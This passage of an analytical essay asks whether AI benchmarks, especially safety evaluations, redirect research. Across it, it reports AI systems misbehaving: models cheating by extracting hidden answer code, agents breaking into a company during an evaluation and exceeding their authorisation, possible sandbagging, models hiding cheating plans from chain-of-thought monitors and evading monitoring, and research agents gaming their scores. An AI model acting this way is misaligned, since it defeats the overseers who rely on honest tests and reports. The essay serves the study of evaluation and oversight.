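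About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with about 55% of those over five years old, but the age trend was not statistically significant. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when all the factors were analyzed together. The effect of test size is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. Keeping test answers private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private answers, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Saturation doesn't show whether a benchmark redirected its field or was absorbed into existing methods, since both ImageNet and GLUE became saturated.

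SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, shows another way a benchmark can lose its usefulness. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a model receives a software project and a description of a fault, and must fix the code so that it passes the project's tests. The 500 problems come from 12 public projects, and developers screened out unfair ones. AI companies soon adopted the score as a standard way to advertise new models.

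By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. A model that solved every other problem in the benchmark would score about 84%, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

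Models could still gain points by having seen the answers. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and each could reproduce details of some problems or their published fixes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. This is strong evidence of contamination, but we can't tell from it how many points each model gained. Passing the tests also didn't guarantee good work. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed fixes that had passed and would not have merged many of them.

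Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Campolo (2025) argues in *State-of-the-Art* that replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one keeps a field moving in small, predictable steps. This describes SWE-bench Pro and SuperGLUE fairly well, as neither required researchers to work differently.

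### What computation and data can explain

Nine benchmarks are too few to show which of the six possible causes matter, because six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways and most of those combinations don't occur here. The nine are also famous, usually because something changed after their release. A fair test would take a random sample of datasets, such as the 4,384 that Papers With Code listed in 2021, record the six conditions at launch, and check years later whether anyone's work had changed. Even this test couldn't show how the same field would have developed without the benchmark.

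No one can observe how these fields would have developed without benchmarks, so Sutton could be right that computation and data drove the changes and benchmarks only recorded them. Much of the history fits his view. Hidden Markov models and convolutional networks had both existed for roughly twenty years before they became dominant. Koch and Peterson accept that deep learning took over mainly because it made better use of data and computing power.

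On the other side, Campolo quotes the statistician David Donoho's claim that machine learning has succeeded essentially in the fields that applied the common task framework systematically. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because benchmarks are easiest to set up where the task is well defined and the answers are easy to check, and learning systems are also most likely to succeed on such tasks.

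Computation and data probably explain most of the changes in method. The benchmarks shifted their timing by a few months for GLUE and perhaps a few years for speech recognition and ImageNet. The comparison with PASCAL VOC is the best evidence that the benchmarks had even this effect.

The argument is much weaker when a field changes which problem it studies. Cheaper processors don't explain why researchers spent a decade defending networks against tiny changes to photographs when few customers were asking for this. They worked on it because Szegedy and colleagues had posed a surprising problem and others had made solutions easy to score.

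## Which proposed AI safety evaluations are likely to redirect research

AI companies already compete for the top place on public benchmarks, and supporters of safety benchmarks want them to compete on safety too. They argue that a widely used test of honesty would lead developers to try to outscore one another, let young researchers build careers on the problem, and give auditors a standard to apply. Even a flawed test might help, because critics can point to its flaws more easily than they can challenge a company's general assurances. *Making progress bars for Alignment*, an invitation to a hackathon, takes a similar view of alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals and values their developers intend. The organisers also usefully challenged participants to build a model that scores very well on a safety benchmark without having the values the benchmark was meant to test.

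Safety benchmarks are no longer rare. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and sorted them by how well people understand the risks they cover:

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks | 170 |
| Risks that researchers expect but don't yet understand well | 33 |
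| Problems known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Unforeseen behaviour | 2 |

About 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on a pass rate, and 68% test models on single exchanges instead of longer conversations. A pass rate can mislead because some requests are much more common than others. For each type of harmful request, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share that a model answers by how often people make such requests. One older Claude model refused 95.1% of hateful requests, which made up 0.14% of a sample of real conversations, and 84.8% of sexual requests, which made up 5.93%. By this formula, it would answer about 7 hateful requests and 900 sexual ones per 100,000 queries. (Yu and colleagues print about 120 for the second figure, which doesn't follow from their formula.) The adjustment still leaves out severity, which matters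 more when one answer could help someone make a weapon.

Fixed questions and pass rates make a benchmark easy to run but also easy to absorb into existing methods, since a developer can train a model on similar questions until its score rises. That training may not improve the model's scores on other benchmarks for the same concept. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently.

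### Whether alignment has a right answer

In *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that this disagreement is to be expected because people have to decide through argument and politics what counts as aligned, interpretable or safe, and their standards conflict. By contrast, whether a photograph contains a bird is a matter of fact, and the rules of Go are fixed before anyone plays.

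Fairness is one of their examples. Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B go on to do so. The program has the same error rates in both groups, flagging 80% of future reoffenders and 20% of everyone else. In group A it flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so 80% of its warnings are right. In group B it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so only half are right. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can equalise the two error rates and also the reliability of its warnings, so the designers of a benchmark have to choose which to reward.

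Lotfi and colleagues fear that researchers will settle on whichever definition gets a leaderboard first, and that ideas which don't raise the score will be abandoned before anyone learns what they are good for. For example, part of the mathematics behind backpropagation came from a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. Nobody could have set a benchmark for that work, because nobody knew it would be useful for neural networks. Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences rank papers separately for novelty and benchmark results and accept the best of each, and that funders protect unfashionable work for a limited period.

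The best reply is that many AI safety questions have factual answers, such as whether a model broke into a computer without permission or whether an auditor found a planted fault. People disagree about borderline cases of harm but agree about many others, and agreement among online workers was enough for ImageNet. Lotfi and colleagues accept that safety research needs metrics, but they object to making scores the main way of judging research before anyone has shown that the scores track the real goal. That objection is narrower and easier to defend than a rejection of all metrics. They are less convincing when they say that being wrong would cause only "some inefficiency", because a crude test might have stopped a company from releasing a harmful model.

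In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a different problem, which I find more serious. There is a fact about whether a very capable AI would turn against its operators, but nobody can safely find out by giving it the chance. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and planted faults, and judge how much these reveal. Adding more tests may not help much. Suppose that each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.03% if they fail independently, but still 20% if they share a flaw and always fail together.

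The forecasts below run to the end of 2028. They are rough judgements, because nine past cases are too few to give a reliable base rate. Researchers ignore most new benchmarks, so the default probability that any one of them will redirect research should be low.

### Dangerous-capability tests and release thresholds

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. They set a threshold in advance, along with the safeguards required if a model crosses it. They then run question sets, simulated attacks and other trials to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well.

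These tests affect how companies release their models. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for two newer models, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI still launched both models on 17 November 2026, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

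Evaluations that set capability thresholds are less likely to change research methods. When a model crosses a threshold, the company can respond by limiting access, filtering answers and monitoring users more closely, which it already knows how to do. The company also sets the thresholds and usually judges its own results. Low scores are hard to interpret because a model may be underperforming on purpose. The commentary raises this worry about GPT-6.2 Astra, which did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biological tests.

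In both 2027 and 2028, at least one leading developer will very likely (90%) delay or restrict a model because of such a test. This forecast would be wrong if, in either year, models crossed thresholds and companies released them with the usual safeguards. These tests are much less likely (about 20%) to cause a lasting change in research methods. That estimate would be too low if several companies adopted a new kind of safeguard, such as filtering hazardous material out of pre-training data, and gave threshold results as the reason.

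### METR's time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed human experts on software and research tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. For OpenAI's o3 the horizon was about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

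Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.7, the model has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 15 minutes. A model with an impressive 50% horizon may therefore be reliable only on much shorter work.

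The measurement has a ceiling because the original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains. Suppose a model completes seven of ten 16-hour tasks. Extending the curve from that point with β at 0.7 gives a horizon of about 37 hours, and one more success would raise it to 63 hours. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had already reached that limit.

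Cheating is a second source of uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected these attempts and whether it counted them as failures. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post about the evaluation before publication.

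METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a secondhand account of its November results, reports that the best models had a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The same models fell short of people on open-ended work that needs judgement. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

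*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objects to forecasters using METR's time horizon to predict how AI will do on real work. In data from inside OpenAI, horizons on real research tasks were much shorter than projections based on METR's chart, and they grew more slowly than projected between June and October 2026. The two measures can differ because a company's daily work often lacks the clear success criteria of METR's tasks.

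METR's time horizon metric has given forecasters a common unit, but it gives developers little reason to change their methods. Customers already pay for models that can work longer, so developers would build them without METR. There is perhaps a 5% chance that the metric will cause a lasting change in how researchers build or align models. If developers said they had adopted a training method because of METR's score, without a commercial reason, that would suggest this estimate is too low.

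METR will probably (70%) stop using the 50% horizon as its main measure of the best models. Measuring longer horizons would require longer tasks, and timing three experts on each of 50 month-long tasks would take about 24,000 hours, or 12 person-years. Models might exceed the new upper limit before that work was finished. This forecast will be wrong if, at the end of 2028, METR still uses the horizon as its main measure and can still separate the leading models with it.

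### Deception and the recognition of tests

Testers commonly check a model for deception by asking it a factual question neutrally and recording the answer as its belief. They then give it a reason to lie, such as the role of a salesman whose product has a defect, and check whether its new answer contradicts the first. This separates lying from ignorance, since a model that gives the same wrong answer both times is mistaken but not deceptive.

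The test works only if the model behaves as it would in real use, so researchers also measure whether models can distinguish tests from real conversations. They show a model transcripts of both and ask how likely each is to come from a test. The usual score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues reported 0.83 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.92 for people.

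Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, although recognition doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement on the company's own test, but if there were 100 cases, a true rate of up to about 3% could still produce no failures. The commentary on GPT-6.2 describes GPT-6 Astra as already very aware of being tested, and OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

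These two kinds of test will probably have different effects. Ordinary deception tests are easy to score, and developers can train models to stop lying in the situations the tests cover. Developers will likely (80%) absorb the main public ones, reaching near-maximum scores with familiar training methods. A public deception test from 2025 or 2026 that still clearly separated the leading models at the end of 2028 would be evidence against this.

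Test recognition looks more like a new problem. More capable models tend to be better at it, so scaling probably makes the result worse, as it does on WMDP. Researchers already use the measure to reject training methods that would otherwise look successful. There is about a 65% chance that it becomes a lasting area of research, with several groups outside the big companies working on it. The forecast is wrong if researchers stop publishing on it or find that recognising a test hardly affects behaviour. The easiest way to improve the score is a bad one, because a developer would only be training the model not to mention that it suspects a test.

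### Written reasoning

Much of the evidence about what models suspect or intend comes from the reasoning they write before answering. Researchers want to know how much this text reveals, which they call its monitorability. In one type of test, they ask a question twice and add a hint the second time, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only about 25% of the time.

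A monitor, usually another language model, can also read the reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but it must do so without constantly flagging honest models. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers suggested scoring monitors by multiplying the share of bad cases they catch by the share of good cases they clear. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. The researchers found that monitors could generally detect more when the reasoning was longer, and that reinforcement learning had not yet noticeably reduced what they could detect.

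This kind of monitoring may be getting less effective. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading it in some tests. OpenAI's monitors may still catch a good deal, but a decline between two closely related models is a reason to keep measuring how well monitoring works.

Unlike most benchmarks, this one is dangerous to optimise directly. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, researchers penalised a model when a monitor detected plans to cheat in its reasoning. The model learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning and often continued to cheat. A good score is therefore informative only if developers haven't trained the model on the monitor's judgements. The benchmark can change research in an unusual way, by discouraging some training methods and any design that replaces written reasoning with unreadable activations.

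Commercial pressure works against readable reasoning, since hidden reasoning might be faster or cheaper. Monitorability tests have about a 40% chance of causing at least two leading developers to abandon or substantially change a training method. We would need the developers' own technical reports to confirm this, because outsiders rarely see methods that a company has rejected. If the leading models stop reasoning in readable text and developers release them anyway, the tests will have failed to redirect the field.

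### Interpretability and simple baselines

Reading a model's activations could provide evidence that its written reasoning leaves out. For several years, many interpretability researchers concentrated on sparse autoencoders, one of the tools used in the auditing studies. They tended to judge these by whether the resulting components looked meaningful. Newer tests measure whether a method performs a useful task better than a much simpler method does.

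AxBench, which researchers at Stanford University published with colleagues in January 2025, covers two such jobs. In the first, a method has to detect whether a text involves a particular concept. In the second, it has to steer a model's answer towards a concept, such as rivers, while the model still does what the user asked. A language model gives each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

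score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is also 0, so a fluent answer about rivers that doesn't address the question gets 0.

On two of Google's small Gemma models, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every other steering method. For detecting a concept, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

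In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders. It had tried using them to detect harmful requests and found that linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, worked better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team's own experiments seem to have mattered more than AxBench, but those experiments made the same kind of comparison. This is unusually direct evidence of redirection, because specialists in the established method moved resources away from it and explained why.

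Conditions also favour a wider change in methods, because rival methods already exist and take few resources to run, and a larger autoencoder would not obviously fix the problem. There is about a 65% chance that comparisons with prompts and probes will lead to a lasting change in the methods most interpretability groups use. This forecast will be wrong if sparse autoencoders or close variants regain their former share of new papers without beating simple baselines.

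This could also turn into entrenchment. Prompting is a good way to get text about rivers, but it doesn't explain how the model produces the text. A method that explained a model's goals might do poorly at steering for years, and researchers who judged it by AxBench would drop it. AxBench can justify giving up sparse autoencoders for the tasks it tests, but it provides little evidence about interpretability methods with other aims.

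### Auditing benchmarks

Audits with planted faults test whether a tool helps someone discover a problem, so they can reward explanation, which steering scores don't. AuditBench also provides test models, so outsiders don't have to build their own.

A shared set of planted faults will probably (60%) become a normal way to compare auditing tools. For that to happen, groups with no connection to AuditBench's creators would have to use it regularly. The forecast fails if the creators remain its main users, or if the result is a collection of private test models that nobody can compare.

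A lasting change in auditing methods that also works on natural faults is less likely, at about 35%. Researchers could raise their AuditBench scores for years by exploiting the training documents behind half of its faults, without getting better at real audits. The 35% estimate would prove too low if researchers repeatedly found serious, previously unknown faults in released models using tools first selected on planted faults.

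### Automated alignment researchers

These forecasts all assume that people do most of the research, which may not be true for much longer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including flattery, deception and obeying jailbreaks. In each run, four agents surveyed the literature. Five more, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them and sharing their results. They tried each method with about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

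The agents had three to five benchmarks for each fault. Their score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that they closed, so raising a model from 40% to 85% counts as 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes a low score on any one benchmark more than an ordinary average does. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.50, and a single 0 makes the combined score 0. The agents could not see the test questions, copy a stronger model's answers or substantially damage the model's general ability.

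The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Their best methods also helped on benchmarks that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every comparison, these methods also improved behaviour in longer conversations run by the auditing program Petri. So the agents were often doing more than fitting particular questions. But when they optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which is a good reason to score each fault in several ways.

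The agents' lead over human researchers is smaller than it first looks. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six human researchers closed 20% on average. But the agents' figure is the best of more than 150 attempts in a run, while the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost, at roughly $4 an hour compared with the $150 paid to each researcher.

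The agents absorbed the benchmarks within about two days, mostly using methods that were already popular. For flattery, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-flattering answers, and for power seeking, 95% were to train it on preferences between better and worse answers. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only ideas that a language model rated as sufficiently novel. The resulting methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks, but in Petri's conversations the new method for power seeking was much better and the one for flattery was worse. Rewarding novelty may therefore reduce the narrowing that Lotfi and colleagues fear, at least when an agent can test unusual ideas easily.

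Claude Sonnet 5 also worked on a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It spent about 60 hours looking for ways to train the model and closed 65% of the safety gap with around 2,400 examples. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released version, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced these figures, so the result doesn't mean that 2,400 examples can replace the full training.

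Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), AI agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces flattery, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. These projects all had ties to Anthropic, and all chose problems where results could be scored, so they are weak evidence about the rest of alignment research.

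Agents may also raise their scores by cheating instead of developing new methods. Chen and colleagues found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier result, and one called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others disguised forbidden training data. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. However, the researchers caught many of the attempts by reading the agents' reasoning, which may become less revealing.

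How fast agents improve on a benchmark depends heavily on how quickly they get their scores. If each experiment took a week, one agent could try 52 ideas in a year, about a third as many as five agents tried here in two days. Faults that appear only during long projects would therefore take longer to fix, and agents have no benchmark to optimise for a fault that nobody has noticed. There is about an 80% chance that by the end of 2028, AI agents will routinely close most of the gap on new public alignment benchmarks within a month, provided the scoring is automatic and each experiment takes hours. This forecast would be proved wrong if well-funded attempts failed to close most of the gap on several such benchmarks within a year.

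People would then influence research more by choosing what to measure than by inventing methods to raise the score. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the benchmarks and refine what the agents find. *Alignment is not solved* suggests that AI models could also help with the harder parts by trying many ideas and repeatedly replicating the most interesting results. Replication would catch lucky scores, but it can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. A benchmark's builders would therefore need to keep checking it against faults found in real use, particularly once the agents' scores are high.
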